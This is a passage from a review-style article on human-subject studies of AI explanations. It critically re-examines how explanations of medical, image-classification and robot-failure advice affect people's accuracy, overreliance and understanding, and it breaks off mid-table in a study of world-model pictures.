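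So doctors used the quality of an explanation as a clue to the quality of the advice. This helps when bad advice comes with a bad explanation, as it usually did with this AI system. But the researchers selected X-rays to cover the range of explanation quality fairly evenly, so misleading cases may be rarer in practice than in the experiment. However, if engineers trained the system to describe X-rays more accurately without improving its diagnoses, its mistakes would be harder to catch.

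### Skin lesions

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, compared people with and without medical training. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026. In the first of its two main experiments, 623 lay people judged whether each of 12 skin photographs showed a harmless mole or melanoma, a dangerous cancer. An AI system was right about ten of the photographs and wrong about two.

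One group saw only the system's prediction and how confident it was. The other groups also saw a heat map, similar photographs with the same diagnosis, or an explanation written by a language model. The table shows how much accuracy changed from people's judgements without AI:

| Change in lay people's accuracy | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +8.6 points | −14.6 points |
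| Prediction and heat map | +9.5 points | −15.3 points |
| Prediction and similar photographs | +10.9 points | −17.0 points |
| Prediction and written explanation | +13.4 points | −21.1 points |

Subtracting the first row gives the effect of adding an explanation. Written explanations led to a gain of 4.8 points when the AI was right and a loss of 6.5 points when it was wrong. After adjustment for differences between participants, the extra loss was 4.8 points, with a confidence interval from 0.3 to 9.3, so the effect could be very small but probably isn't zero.

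Because there were only two possible answers, every such gain or loss means that more people agreed with the AI. Written explanations made people agree more with both its right and wrong answers, so there is no sign that they helped people tell right answers from wrong ones.

Overall, accuracy rose by 7.7 points with written explanations and 4.8 points with the prediction alone. But at the rates in the table, written explanations help more than the prediction alone only if the AI is right more than about 58% of the time. Lay people will have little idea whether a particular app is right that often, especially for unusual moles.

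The written explanations were more often based on signs that were ambiguous or only partly present than on invented ones, which were rare. In one case, the AI misclassified an irregular but harmless mole as melanoma. According to the explanation, one half of the mole did not match the other, which is a recognised warning sign. A lay person could see in the photograph that the mole was uneven and become more confident in the wrong diagnosis.

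The other main experiment gave 153 primary care physicians a much harder task. They had to name the skin disease in each photograph, with a list of 445 diseases to help them type their answers. Their first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time without AI. With AI, this rose by about 21 percentage points. Wrong advice had almost no effect on their accuracy, whatever explanation came with it.

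Xu and colleagues conclude that the physicians resisted the AI's mistakes. In Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, Xu suggests that experts can check an explanation against what they know, while for less experienced people the explanation may become part of the evidence. This is plausible, but the accuracy figures are weak evidence for it. Physicians who were right only about one time in nine could not become much less accurate. If a physician replaced their own wrong diagnosis with the AI's, their accuracy would not change, although the AI had influenced them. Counting how often physicians adopted the AI's wrong answers would be a better test.

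The researchers gave the same task to 320 medical students, and a larger proportion of the students than of the physicians were right only when the AI was right. This supports the idea that experience protects people. But the measure has a similar weakness, since someone who ignored the AI's wrong advice and gave a different wrong diagnosis would count as deferring to it.

It is also unclear whether explanations helped or harmed the physicians. Zewe, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, reports that physicians did best with only a prediction. Their accuracy rose by 25.8 points with the prediction alone and by 17.7 points with a written explanation. But the confidence interval for the difference between the two runs from a loss of about 21 points with the explanation to a gain of about 4.

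Half of the participants in each experiment saw the AI's suggestion before making their own judgement. Among physicians with written explanations, the share who were right only when the AI was right was 19 points higher if they saw the suggestion first, but the order had no detectable effect on final accuracy. The apartment experiments also found less harm when people made their own estimates first. Asking for a judgement before showing the explanation is therefore a promising precaution, though neither study establishes how well it works.

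### When checking is cheap

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) mainly argues that people often accept wrong outputs because checking them isn't worth the effort. In many earlier experiments, checking the explanation took about as much work as doing the task. For example, an AI system might estimate a meal's calories from a photograph and list the calories in each ingredient as its explanation. To check the list, a person has to estimate the calories in each ingredient and add them up, which is no easier than estimating the whole meal.

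Vasconcelos and colleagues treat this as a choice between three strategies: doing the task alone, checking the AI's answer, or simply accepting it. In a simplified form, which assumes that checking always catches a mistake, a person should check when

chance that the AI is wrong × value of catching the mistake > effort of checking

Suppose the AI is wrong one time in five and a right answer earns 50 cents. Checking an answer then raises a person's expected earnings by at most ten cents, so it is worthwhile only if they value the effort at less than that. If an explanation reduces the effort from the equivalent of 15 cents to five, people should start to check and accept fewer mistakes. If it reduces the effort only from 15 cents to 12, they should go on accepting the AI's answers, and a researcher would find that the explanation had no effect.

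The researchers tested this in five studies with 731 people, who looked for the exit of a maze with the help of a simulated AI. They measured overreliance, or how often people agreed with the AI when it was wrong.

- With easy mazes, explanations did not reduce overreliance compared with the AI's answer alone. With harder mazes, they did.
- Explanations reduced overreliance more when they were easier to understand.
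- People relied less on wrong answers when a correct answer earned more money.
- People put a higher monetary value on explanations that were easier to understand, and on explanations for harder mazes.

Overreliance measures only how often people accept the AI's wrong answers, so it could fall because they had become more suspicious of all its answers. Something like this happened in an earlier experiment that Vasconcelos and colleagues describe. When measures such as a delay before the explanation were used to make people think harder, they accepted fewer wrong answers but also fewer right ones. General suspicion is a less likely reason for the maze results, since it wouldn't easily account for why explanations helped more in harder mazes.

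The maze studies are good evidence that explanations can help people catch mistakes, and that how much effort checking takes matters. They also show why a researcher shouldn't conclude from one task that explanations are useless. But a maze is an unusually favourable case, because anyone can tell whether a route works, and following a proposed route is much easier than finding one. If the AI draws a route that crosses a wall, the mistake is visible in the explanation.

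### What a check can reveal

Making an explanation easy to check doesn't seem to be enough to help people recognise mistakes. The lay person in the skin experiment could easily check whether the mole was uneven, but it was harder to know that harmless moles can be uneven too. Better motivation wouldn't have supplied that knowledge. The check tested only the part of the explanation that was true, and confirming that part made the wrong diagnosis more convincing.

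Most adults know that a one-bedroom apartment has little use for three bathrooms, so people who saw the apartment formula had the knowledge to spot the mistake. But the formula drew their attention to the factors the model had counted, and the mistake came from something it had left out. Someone who carefully multiplied the number of bathrooms by $350,000 would have found the arithmetic correct. The warning helped because it pointed to the missing consideration.

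The heat maps in Shen and Huang's experiment had a different limitation. They showed which parts of an image influenced the classifier's prediction, but not what it predicted. A heat map that highlights a whole animal does little to help users work out which of several similar animals the classifier predicted.

Explanations therefore seem most likely to reveal a mistake when the mistake shows up in the explanation and the person can recognise it there with less work than solving the problem alone. The mazes meet both conditions. The combination of text and heat map for X-rays may partly meet them, because a doctor can compare the place the text describes with the place the heat map highlights, and both with the X-ray. That could be why the combination helped when flawed explanations accompanied wrong advice. The benefit didn't come from saving time, since doctors spent about 43 seconds on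 each X-ray with both explanations and 36 seconds with none.

Researchers could test whether the main obstacle is effort or missing knowledge by repeating the skin experiment, paying some participants a bonus for each correct diagnosis and first teaching others what harmless irregular moles look like. If the bonus stopped written explanations from making wrong diagnoses more persuasive, the main obstacle would be effort, and designers should make explanations quicker to check. If only the lesson worked, people would need that knowledge before an explanation could help them.

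## How much harm does an inaccurate explanation do?

Developers of explanation methods often compare them by correctness, and assume that people understand a system better when its explanations are more correct. Baer and colleagues tested this assumption in their experiment on curves and heat maps. Each of the 200 participants made 20 practice and 20 test predictions with heat maps at one of four levels of correctness: 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%.

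At the 85% level, 85% of the highlighted stretch lay over the part of the curve that decided the AI's answer, and the other 15% lay beside it. The heat maps had the same colours and smoothness at every level. They differed only in how far the researchers had slid the highlight left or right.

### Why the curves were artificial

The researchers made each curve from a random zigzag of 200 points and added a peak or a valley, 30 points long, at a random place. A peak meant Class A and a valley meant Class B. The answers came from this rule rather than from a trained model.

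Nobody knows for certain what produced a real classifier's output, so researchers can only estimate how correct an explanation is, and different methods can disagree. Baer and colleagues wrote the rule that produced the outputs, so they could set an explanation's correctness exactly.

Artificial curves also made participants rely on the heat map. The random zigzags had peaks and valleys about as large as the added ones, so participants couldn't tell from the curve alone which one mattered. In experiments with photographs, people can often guess a classifier's answer from the picture, however poor the explanation is.

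### What happened as correctness fell

Half of the test curves belonged to each class, so a person who guessed would score about 50%. The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals.

| Correctness of the heat maps | Average accuracy | Difference from fully correct heat maps | People who named the right rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | −6.6 points (−14.8 to +1.7) | 17 of 51 |
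| 70% | 54.4% | −14.6 points (−22.2 to −7.0) | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | −16.5 points (−24.0 to −9.0) | 2 of 48 |

Accuracy clearly fell at 70% and 55%. The result for 85% is inconclusive, since it is consistent with anything from no loss to a loss of almost 15 points. The researchers found no further fall between 70% and 55%, and could rule out one of ten points or more. They suggest a threshold somewhere between 100% and 70%, below which further errors make little difference.

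The results fit a steady decline just as well. The estimated losses from 100% to 85% correctness and from 85% to 70% were similar, at 6.6 and 8.1 points. At 70%, people were only about four points above guessing, so their accuracy had almost no room to fall. It could have dropped another ten points only if the heat maps had consistently steered people to the opposite class. In an easier task, where accuracy has more room to fall, the difference between 70% and 55% might matter a great deal.

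A heat map can be almost useless even when most of it is in the right place. It is hard to say how often this happens with real explanation methods, because their correctness scores depend on which measure a researcher picks, and their errors may be scattered across the input rather than shifted to one side.

### Why correct heat maps helped only some people

Even with fully correct heat maps, many participants did no better than chance. Scores in this group formed two clusters, one high and one near 50%. Lower correctness mainly reduced the number of high scores, and nobody who saw heat maps at 70% or 55% correctness got more than 15 of the 20 test predictions right.

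One likely reason is that the heat map showed people where to look but not what to look for. They still had to work out from the practice curves that a peak meant one class and a valley the other. Some people seem to have paid attention only to the colours. When asked what pattern the AI used, 23 of the 200 described only the highlighting, writing for example that the AI "focused on the hot areas". Six of those 23 had seen fully correct heat maps. The study took place online, so some participants may also not have tried hard.

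About half of the people who predicted well with fully correct heat maps could not name the rule. One reason may be that an abstract shape is hard to describe. Baer and colleagues also suggest that these people may have learned how to use the heat map without learning how the AI decided. They would then be unable to predict well when the heat map was wrong or missing.

At 85% correctness, nine of the 17 people who named the right rule still got fewer than 16 test predictions right. Some may have received credit for briefly mentioning "peaks" without understanding much. Others may have known the rule but misapplied it when the highlight cut off part of a peak.

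People's ratings of their own understanding fell much less than their scores. With fully correct heat maps, 59% agreed that they understood how the AI worked. At 70% correctness, 40% still agreed, and at 55% correctness, 37% did, although they were predicting little better than chance.

With fully correct heat maps, people who gave higher ratings also tended to predict better. The correlations for the five rating questions ranged from 0.28 to 0.43, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. In the other groups, most correlations were close to zero. This was almost inevitable at the two lowest levels of correctness, because most of the variation in scores there was luck. The standard deviations were 13 and 12.5 points, and guessing alone would have produced about 11. The 85% group is more informative because some people in it did predict well, yet most ratings still had little relationship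 to how well people predicted.

### A loss of benefit is not the same as harm

Every participant saw heat maps, so the experiment cannot show that a bad heat map is worse than none. Even with a group that saw no heat maps, this task could hardly have revealed such harm. The researchers designed the curves to be nearly unreadable without help, so this group would probably have scored about 50%, while people who saw the worst heat maps scored 52.5%.

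The simulated AI also never made a mistake. A correct heat map was therefore right about both the AI and the task, and participants never had to recognise a failure. Baer and colleagues suggest separately varying whether the AI is correct and whether the explanation is correct, which would show whether people notice flawed reasoning when an explanation accurately reveals it.

An explanation can do measurable harm only if people have something to lose, such as a skill they already have or would otherwise pick up. Experiments on buildings, puzzles and birds meet this condition better, and they use plainly wrong explanations rather than slightly inaccurate ones. But these explanations are wrong in the sense that they don't fit the building, the puzzle or the AI's answer, which is a separate question from whether they match what the AI did.

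### Wrong reasons for right answers

For *Don't be Fooled*, Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues asked 160 people to identify buildings as Art Nouveau, Art Deco or Georgian. Participants first classified six photographs alone, then 12 with whatever help their group received, and finally six more alone. The AI's advice was always right. The language model GPT-4o wrote the explanations, some of which were wrong. The wrong ones mentioned features visible in the photograph but attributed the building's look to traits of another style.

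The wrong explanations might have taught people false rules that would hurt them once the AI was gone. The researchers call this a misinformation effect, after studies by Loftus and others in which wrong information changed people's memory of an event. Each group had 40 people. A random guess would be right a third of the time. The first column of figures is calculated from the reported gains.

| Help with the middle 12 photographs | Before | With the help | Afterwards, alone |
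|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54% | 60.8% | 51.3% |
| AI's answer only | 52% | 87.9% | 65.4% |
| AI's answer and a right explanation | 59% | 92.5% | 72.5% |
| AI's answer and a wrong explanation | 52% | 86.0% | 63.3% |

This study's results don't support the claim that wrong explanations left people worse at the task afterwards, although the claim appears in its own summary and Baer and colleagues cite the study as evidence for it. People who had seen wrong explanations did better alone at the end than at the start, and better than people who had never had any help. They scored 2.1 points lower than people who had seen the AI's answers without explanations, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.36). The test statistic implies a confidence interval from about −13 to +9 points, so substantial harm remains possible.

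The gap between wrong and right explanations was larger, at 9.2 points on the last test, but the group that received right explanations started about 6.7 points ahead. From the first test to the last, people improved by 11.2 points with wrong explanations and 13.7 with right ones, a difference that was far from statistically significant.

The 2024 version of *Don't be Fooled* counted the 9.2-point gap as support for the researchers' prediction, with a p-value of 0.085. The version published in November 2025 has the same figures but concludes that they do not support the prediction. It still argues that wrong explanations damaged what people retained, because people who saw them had the largest drop in accuracy when the AI's help ended. Their accuracy dropped by 22.7 points, compared with 22.5 for people who had seen only the AI's answers, so nearly all of the drop must come from losing access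 to AI answers that were always right.

The wrong explanations did little harm, possibly because participants could learn the architectural styles from twelve correctly labelled photographs. They could also open a description of each style while they worked.

What people wrote gives better evidence of harm. At the end, participants described each style in their own words, and a language model scored the descriptions. Its scores agreed fairly well with those of two human coders. People who had seen wrong explanations scored 54.6%, compared with 62.4% for people who had seen the same AI answers without explanations, a signed effect of −7.8 points. This difference was just significant after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.046).

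Even this result calls for some caution. The researchers used a one-sided test for harm, which makes it easier to reach significance. People who received correct explanations scored 60.0%, also slightly below those who received no explanations. People with no AI at all scored 57.2%, not significantly different from the group with wrong explanations.

While the AI was still helping, wrong explanations lowered accuracy by a significant 6.5 points compared with right ones, but by only 1.9 points compared with no explanation, a difference that was not significant. Without the advice-only group, researchers would have seen only the first difference and could easily have interpreted it as harm.

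### Logic puzzles

A wrong reason can also make people reject a right answer. Cabitza and colleagues call this the "XAI halo effect", because a poor explanation makes the advice that comes with it seem worse. They gave 19 logic puzzles to 22 master's students in AI, with answers from a simulated version of ChatGPT. In one puzzle, the word "flowers" was the odd one out because the other words were particular flowers. The simulated chatbot chose the right word but said the others were colours.

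Of the 13 puzzles with a right answer, seven came with a good explanation and six with a misleading one. Students were significantly more accurate when the explanation was good. A randomly picked student score from the good-explanation condition would be higher than one from the misleading-explanation condition about 79% of the time.

However, the good and misleading explanations belonged to different puzzles. If the six puzzles with misleading explanations were harder, accuracy would have been lower on them whatever the chatbot said. The experiment also had no condition in which the chatbot gave an answer without an explanation. Even with misleading explanations, right answers helped students overall compared with their first attempts, so the misleading explanations may have reduced the benefit of the advice without making students worse off.

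Cabitza and colleagues also report that misleading explanations hurt weaker students more than stronger ones. But they identified weaker students by their accuracy in the experiment itself, so a student whom the explanations badly misled would have scored low and been counted as weaker. The comparison also covered only the top and bottom quarters of 22 students.

Students were about as confident after misleading explanations as after good ones (p = 0.086). The researchers take this as a sign that the students were satisfied with the misleading explanations and noticed nothing wrong. But the chatbot's answer was right, so satisfied students would have accepted it. Accuracy fell because some students gave a different answer, and at least some of them must have doubted the chatbot. The study had too few participants for the similar confidence ratings to show whether students noticed a problem.

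### Birds and expertise

Experts should be better at spotting a bad explanation. Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making*, tested this with 136 people, divided by a bird identification test into 83 experts and 53 non-experts. Each person named the species in 12 photographs, saw an AI's answer with an explanation, and answered again. The AI was right about six of the birds and wrong about the other six. In each group of six, three explanations were correct and three incorrect.

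Some participants got a sentence about the bird's features, such as a yellow belly and a grey head. Others got the three training photographs the software rated most similar to the bird. Morrison and colleagues called these photographs a correct explanation if they all showed the species the AI had named, and an incorrect one if at least two showed something else.

Correct explanations led experts to give up right answers much more often than incorrect ones did. When experts had first named the right bird and the AI then gave a wrong answer, they kept their own answer 57% of the time if the photographs didn't match the AI's answer, but only 29% of the time if all three photographs matched it.

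The labels partly explain this odd result. In one case, the AI mistook a Tennessee Warbler for an Orange-crowned Warbler, but the three similar photographs all showed Tennessee Warblers. The study counts this explanation as incorrect because it doesn't fit the AI's answer. But users often need an explanation that conflicts with a wrong answer, and this one shows an expert what the bird is. It may also accurately reflect what the software found similar.

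Judging from the reported figures, non-experts identified only about one bird in 12 without help, so the AI could rarely lead them to abandon a right answer. But they could still lose the benefit of right advice, which they followed 26 percentage points less often when the photographs didn't match it. Their overall accuracy was 49% with matching photographs and 37% with mismatched ones.

Errors in written explanations made much less difference. A factual error lowered non-experts' use of correct advice by only three points, which was not significant. People can see at a glance that three photographs show different birds, but they need to know the species to recognise that a sentence gives the wrong head colour.

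The researchers also varied the tone of the explanations, using words such as "definitely" in some, "might be" in others, and neutral wording in the rest. They found no effect on how people used the advice, but each person saw only four birds in each tone, so a small effect could have gone unnoticed. Many participants still had views about tone, and 31 wanted it to reflect how confident the AI was.

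To summarise the harm, Morrison and colleagues propose a measure called "deception of reliance", although nobody in the experiment intended to deceive. It combines the change in relative AI reliance (how often people switch to right advice) with the change in relative self-reliance (how often they resist wrong advice):

Deception of reliance = √[(change in AI reliance)² + (change in self-reliance)²]

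Squaring removes the signs, so this number cannot show whether an explanation helped or harmed. The two changes it combines are far more useful separately. For experts who saw photographs, the number was 0.32. It combined a gain of 0.16 in AI reliance when the photographs matched, which was only weakly supported (p = 0.10), and a loss of 0.28 in self-reliance.

The experiment cannot show whether any of these explanations was worse than none, because everyone saw explanations.

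### Explanations with no basis at all

In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2023) included a group without explanations. They asked 80 people whether each of ten old Eurovision songs had come first or last in the contest. Participants read the lyrics, heard a 20-second clip and chose an answer. They then saw the predictions of a supposed AI, designed to be right half the time, and could change their answers.

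Half of the participants also saw what the researchers call bogus explanations. To make each one, the researchers picked a line of the lyrics at random and asked ChatGPT to explain the prediction as if that line had mattered most. The explanations sounded reasonable but had no connection to how the system made its predictions.

The study offers very thin evidence for its summary's claim that people with bogus explanations followed the AI less but reported trusting it more. Seven of the 40 people with explanations switched to the AI's answer at least once, compared with ten of the 40 without. When the AI disagreed with them, both groups switched 8% of the time on average. The group with explanations had also been right more often before seeing any predictions (70% compared with 63%), so its members had less reason to change their answers.

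On a trust scale from −2 to +2, the median score was −0.22 with explanations and −0.55 without. Only 31 of the 80 people filled in that questionnaire. Spillner and colleagues found no statistically significant differences in people's willingness to switch or their views of the AI, and they present the study as a first step towards a larger one.

Participants knew that the AI had worked only from the artist's name, the country and the lyrics, yet some explanations praised the singer's delivery or the upbeat tempo. In their written answers, none of the 23 people who commented on the explanations pointed out this discrepancy. Two named musical features, such as the melody, as the basis for the AI's predictions. Most found the explanations at least somewhat plausible, though several thought that the AI had too little information to predict well.

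### Did people misunderstand the system, or only trust it differently?

Baer and colleagues object that the experiments on buildings, puzzles and birds measured how well people did a task with an AI's help, so wrong explanations may have changed only how much people trusted its advice.

The objection applies well to the bird experiment. Matching photographs made experts accept more of the AI's answers, both right and wrong. The experts seem to have become more willing to accept answers in general, and the results don't show that anyone learned how the classifier worked. The puzzle experiment has the same weakness, and its puzzles also differed from one another.

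The objection applies less well to the buildings. Participants took the final test and described the styles without any advice, so their trust in a particular answer could not affect the result. The lower quality of their descriptions is therefore still evidence, though not very strong evidence, that a wrong explanation can damage what people know. But the damage was to their knowledge of architecture, and someone could describe Art Deco perfectly without knowing how GPT-4o recognises it.

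Only the experiment with curves tested whether people could predict the system itself. It still shows that people lost most of the advantage of correct heat maps when correctness fell to 70%. The size of that loss is specific to a task in which the heat map was almost the only source of information. People who can inspect the input themselves might lose less from an inaccurate explanation, but it could also damage their existing knowledge.

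The objection matters less for noticing a failure, which is one part of understanding it. An expert who sees three matching photographs and abandons the right species has missed the AI's mistake, whether because of misplaced trust or a false idea of how the classifier works. The cause matters when choosing a remedy. If the problem is trust, it may help to warn people that three matching photographs can accompany a wrong answer, but people who have learned a false rule will also need to learn the right one.

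## Do robots' explanations of their failures help or confuse?

When a robot stops, someone nearby often has to get it going again, so researchers can test whether an explanation helps people fix the failure as well as identify its cause. Das and colleagues tested both in 2021, and later robot studies borrowed from their design.

Their simulated robot, which carried objects such as a milk carton to a kitchen counter, could fail for six reasons. The object could be too far away, too close to other objects, hidden, or missing, or the robot could lose track of its position or have a motor control fault. With five objects, this made 30 different failures.

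Seventy people first watched the robot succeed three times. They then saw six failures without any explanation, one for each reason, and gave a cause and a remedy for each. Finally, they did the same for 12 more failures. One group still received no explanation, and the other four received different ones:

- the failed action, for example that the robot could not find the object
- the failed action and its cause, for example that the object was hidden from view
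- the failed action and the last thing the robot had done successfully
- all three pieces of information.

Everyone first answered without explanations, so Das and colleagues could compare how much each group improved. The table gives the differences in improvement, in standard deviations calculated from the reported test statistics.

| Comparison | Naming the cause | Choosing the remedy |
|---|---|---|
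| Explanations with the cause, against no explanation | about 1.2 (p = 0.001) | about 1.0 (p = 0.007) |
| Explanations with the last success, against no explanation | about 1.1 (p = 0.003) | about 1.0 (p = 0.006) |
| Explanations with the cause, against those without it | about 0.8 (p = 0.014) | No significant difference reported |

These gains are large, but the second row does not show that hearing about the last success helped. Half of the people in that comparison also heard the cause of the failure, which could account for the gain. The overall test found that hearing about the last success had no significant effect on the choice of remedy (p = 0.25).

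Some of the gains in naming the cause may also come from people simply repeating the explanation. Choosing a remedy requires one more step, though a short one in this task.

### Does it help to name only the failed action?

Naming the failed action is the easiest explanation to produce, because a robot can usually identify which action failed even when it cannot identify the cause. Das, Banerjee and Chernova (2020), in *Explainable AI for System Failures*, compared this explanation with no explanation and with one that added the cause. Their 45 participants chose the right remedy significantly more often when they also heard the cause than when they heard only the failed action.

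The paper is less clear about whether naming only the failed action helped more than giving no explanation. Das and colleagues first report that either explanation helped people find remedies, but then conclude that naming only the failed action did not help significantly more with this than no explanation. They base this conclusion on how difficult people said the task was, not on the remedies people chose. The short explanation may have improved people's choices without making the task feel easier.

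*Reactive or Proactive?* (LeMasurier, Gautam and colleagues, 2024) is more detailed because it reports which wrong causes people chose. In the study, 186 people watched three videos of a real robot that had to pick up a screw and place it in a caddy (a tray). In each video, an experimenter interfered in a different way, and the robot gave a different kind of explanation. It said only that it could not complete its task, named the action that had failed, or, before attempting an action, named the problem that would make that action fail.

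| Share who named the right cause | "I could not complete my task" | Failed action | Underlying problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| The screw bin was empty | 24% | 38% | 63% |
| Someone moved the screw bin | 59% | 57% | 73% |
| The caddy was out of reach | 33% | 39% | 81% |
| All three failures | 39% | 45% | 73% |

Naming the failed action improved the overall result by only about five percentage points, but it had a much larger effect on people's wrong answers when the bin was empty. In that case, the robot truthfully explained that it could not pick up a screw because it could not detect one.

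| Answer about the empty bin | "I could not complete my task" | Failed action | Underlying problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| There were no screws in the bin (right) | 24% | 38% | 63% |
| The robot could not detect the screws in the bin | 5% | 52% | 27% |
| Anything else, including "not sure" | 71% | 10% | 10% |

After hearing that the robot could not detect a screw, more than half of these viewers wrongly concluded that the screws were there. This is the reverse of Ben's mistake about the missing remote.

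The signed effect was still positive, at about 14 points, though the figures are also compatible with a small loss. Most people who chose the false cause would probably have been wrong or unsure without the explanation. But a quarter of those told only that the robot had failed said they were not sure. An unsure worker might look in the bin, while one who believes the robot cannot see the screws might clean its camera instead.

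The test's wording may have exaggerated the problem. The false answer repeated the robot's phrase about detecting screws, so some people may have chosen it because it sounded familiar. LeMasurier and colleagues regard choosing this answer as a sign of partial understanding, since the people who chose it knew that the failure involved finding screws.

The researchers recognised that explanations might have "a negative influence if they are confusing", and tried to test this by asking people whether the explanation had helped them understand. On a seven-point scale, the average rating was 2.4 when the robot said only that it had failed, 4.9 when it gave the failed action and 5.9 when it gave the underlying problem. Most of the rise in ratings therefore came with the failed action, even though most of the rise in correct answers came with the underlying problem. People were also more confident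 about the cause when they heard the failed action than when they heard only that the robot had failed.

### When is less detail enough?

Naming the cause of a failure is useful only if people cannot see it for themselves. In *Effects of Explanation Strategies to Resolve Failures in Human-Robot Collaboration*, Khanna, Yadollahi and colleagues (2023) asked 55 people to work with a Baxter robot to fill a shelf with household objects, in four rounds of four objects each. The robot failed to pick up, carry or place nine of the 16 objects, and the person had to help.

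The robot used four levels of detail:

| Level | What the robot did |
|---|---|
| None | Shook its head and moved its arm to indicate the problem, without speaking |
| Low | Also named the failed action and made a brief request, such as "Place it for me" |
| Medium | Also gave the cause, for example that the destination was out of reach |
| High | Also mentioned its last successful action and made a more specific request |

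In the first round, everyone resolved the robot's failures to pick up an object, whatever the robot said. They could see the object still on the table and hand it over. More detailed explanations clearly helped when the robot could not place an object. Only two of the 11 people given low-detail explanations put it in the right place, compared with 20 of the 33 given high-detail ones.

Khanna and colleagues suggest that people understood the robot had failed but put the object on the upper shelf because they did not realise it belonged on the lower one. The high-detail version asked them to put it on the part of the shelf the robot could not reach. This extra instruction may have helped more than the account of the failure.

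For carrying failures, medium-detail explanations may have hindered people, but the difference in success between low and medium detail could easily be chance. Nine of 11 people succeeded with low detail, six of 11 with medium and 32 of 33 with high, so the gap between low and medium is only three people, and it involves only one object. People with medium detail also took significantly longer than those with low detail. Khanna and colleagues take these results as support for the view that extra information can hinder people if it does not point to a cause or a remedy. But the medium explanation did give the cause, that the object was too heavy for the robot's arm. In the last two rounds, everyone with medium detail resolved the carrying failures.

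Two of the five groups tested whether a robot can start with detailed explanations and shorten them later. In one, the detail fell by a level each round until the robot stopped speaking. In the other, it dropped from high to low after the first round and stayed there. The researchers seem to have swapped their tables of success rates for the last two rounds, since their discussion describes a fall when the robot stopped speaking and the tables show a rise. With the tables exchanged, these are the results for placing objects:

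| Detail over the four rounds | Succeeded in round 3 | Succeeded in round 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Always low | 2 of 11 | 2 of 11 |
| Always high | 8 of 11 | 8 of 11 |
| High, medium, low, none | 5 of 11 | 2 of 11 |
| High, low, low, low | 7 of 11 | 4 of 11 |

People may have remembered the earlier details for a while, which would be a good reason to shorten explanations gradually. But groups of 11 are too small to show this reliably, or to support the researchers' conclusion that people whose explanations became less detailed did about as well at the end as people who always received high detail.

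Satisfaction was a poor indicator of success. After the first round, it did not differ significantly between the three levels of speech, although people given high detail were over three times as likely to place the object correctly as those given low detail.

### Details that hide the cause

Das and Chernova came closer to testing whether irrelevant detail causes problems. In their main experiment, 90 people looked at cluttered household scenes in which a robot could not pick up an object. The software described the object's position relative to the things around it and some of its properties, such as fragility. One version of the explanation listed every relationship involving the object. Another ranked them and gave only those most relevant to the failure.

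People who received the ranked version improved significantly more at naming the cause. This was true even when the researchers replaced the software's descriptions of the scenes with correct ones, so the software's errors cannot explain the difference.

The irrelevant details could mislead participants as well as distract them. The explanation began "the robot could not pick up the object because" and then gave the whole list, so it could present a detail that was true of the scene as a cause when it was not one. Participants could select several causes and lost marks for wrong ones, so anyone who believed the whole sentence would have scored poorly. For failures caused by an object's properties, the extra details reduced the explanation's benefit, but people given the full list still improved more than people given no explanation.

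### What does the listener already know?

A robot can give a specific cause or request that is still useless to someone who does not know the words it uses. *Toward Human-in-the-Loop Robot Failure Recovery* (Ekpo, Vijay and colleagues, September 2026) tested this by giving the same request for help to people who had different information.

In a browser game, 62 people wrote requests on behalf of a robot, and 178 others tried to carry them out. Some of these listeners saw information that the others did not, such as labels on the robot's parts. Across the 321 requests with results from both groups, informed listeners succeeded 76.9% of the time and uninformed listeners 60.1%, although the writers had known what information a listener might lack.

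The gap was largest when listeners had to connect two robot parts with invented names, such as "Vornak":

| How the request identified the parts | Number of requests | Informed listeners succeeded | Uninformed listeners succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names only | 19 | 88.9% | 7.3% |
| Names and a visible description | 43 | 93.6% | 57.9% |
| A visible description only | 43 | 85.7% | 68.8% |

A researcher who tested the names only on informed people would have judged these requests excellent. The table also raises the possibility that an unfamiliar name hinders people even when it comes with a description. But the writers chose their own wording, and those who left out the names may have written better descriptions.

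The gap was not significant when listeners had to find an object in a building. Uninformed listeners could learn a room's name by entering it, but they could not find out by exploring which part was the Vornak. Ekpo and colleagues therefore recommend that robots prioritize information that people cannot easily find out for themselves. The Baxter robot's placing failures fit this advice, since people could see that the robot was stuck but not where the object belonged.

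The problem remained when language models wrote the requests. Three recent models wrote 24 requests, which 70 people tried to carry out. Informed listeners succeeded 73.9% of the time and uninformed listeners 57.5%. The models wrote each request for both audiences, so they might do better if told who was listening.

A small gap between informed and uninformed listeners does not show that a request is good. The researchers compared two methods of choosing one request for each of eight scenes. The first chose requests with the most useful task information, and its choices worked for 87.5% of informed listeners and 25% of uninformed ones. The second used a model of how likely listeners were to succeed, and its choices worked for 62.5% of each group. It closed the gap partly by serving informed listeners less well. With eight requests per method, these figures are only illustrative.

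Everyone in the game had a request to act on, so the study cannot show whether a request with an unfamiliar term is worse than no request. It does show that the same request can be clear to one person and almost useless to another.

### Showing people what the machine expected

A system can explain a failure by showing how the world would have had to look for the system to succeed, instead of describing the failure in words. Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* with agents that learn by trial and error which actions earn a reward.

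Such an agent can also learn a world model, which predicts what will happen after an action:

probability of the next state, given the current state and the action

Singh and colleagues added a model that works backwards:

probability of the earlier state, given the later state and the action

Suppose a user expected the agent to pick up a cup, but it walked past. The ordinary world model predicts what would have happened if the agent had picked up the cup. The reverse model then generates a picture of the situation that would have led to that outcome. If the cup is on a table in the picture but on the floor in reality, the user can see that the agent expected it to be on the table.

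The researchers tested these pictures with 70 people. Each watched a game character fail to make coffee in four scenarios. The recipes used strange ingredients such as lava, so people could not rely on common sense. Everyone saw a video and four snapshots, and 37 people also saw a generated picture beside each snapshot. To name the cause of a failure, participants had to choose the right object and say what had happened to it. A random guess had a 1 in 16 chance of being right.

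| What the researchers changed | Right without pictures | Right with pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Removed an object the recipe did not need | 3% | 27% |
| Moved a necessary object | 33% | 86% |
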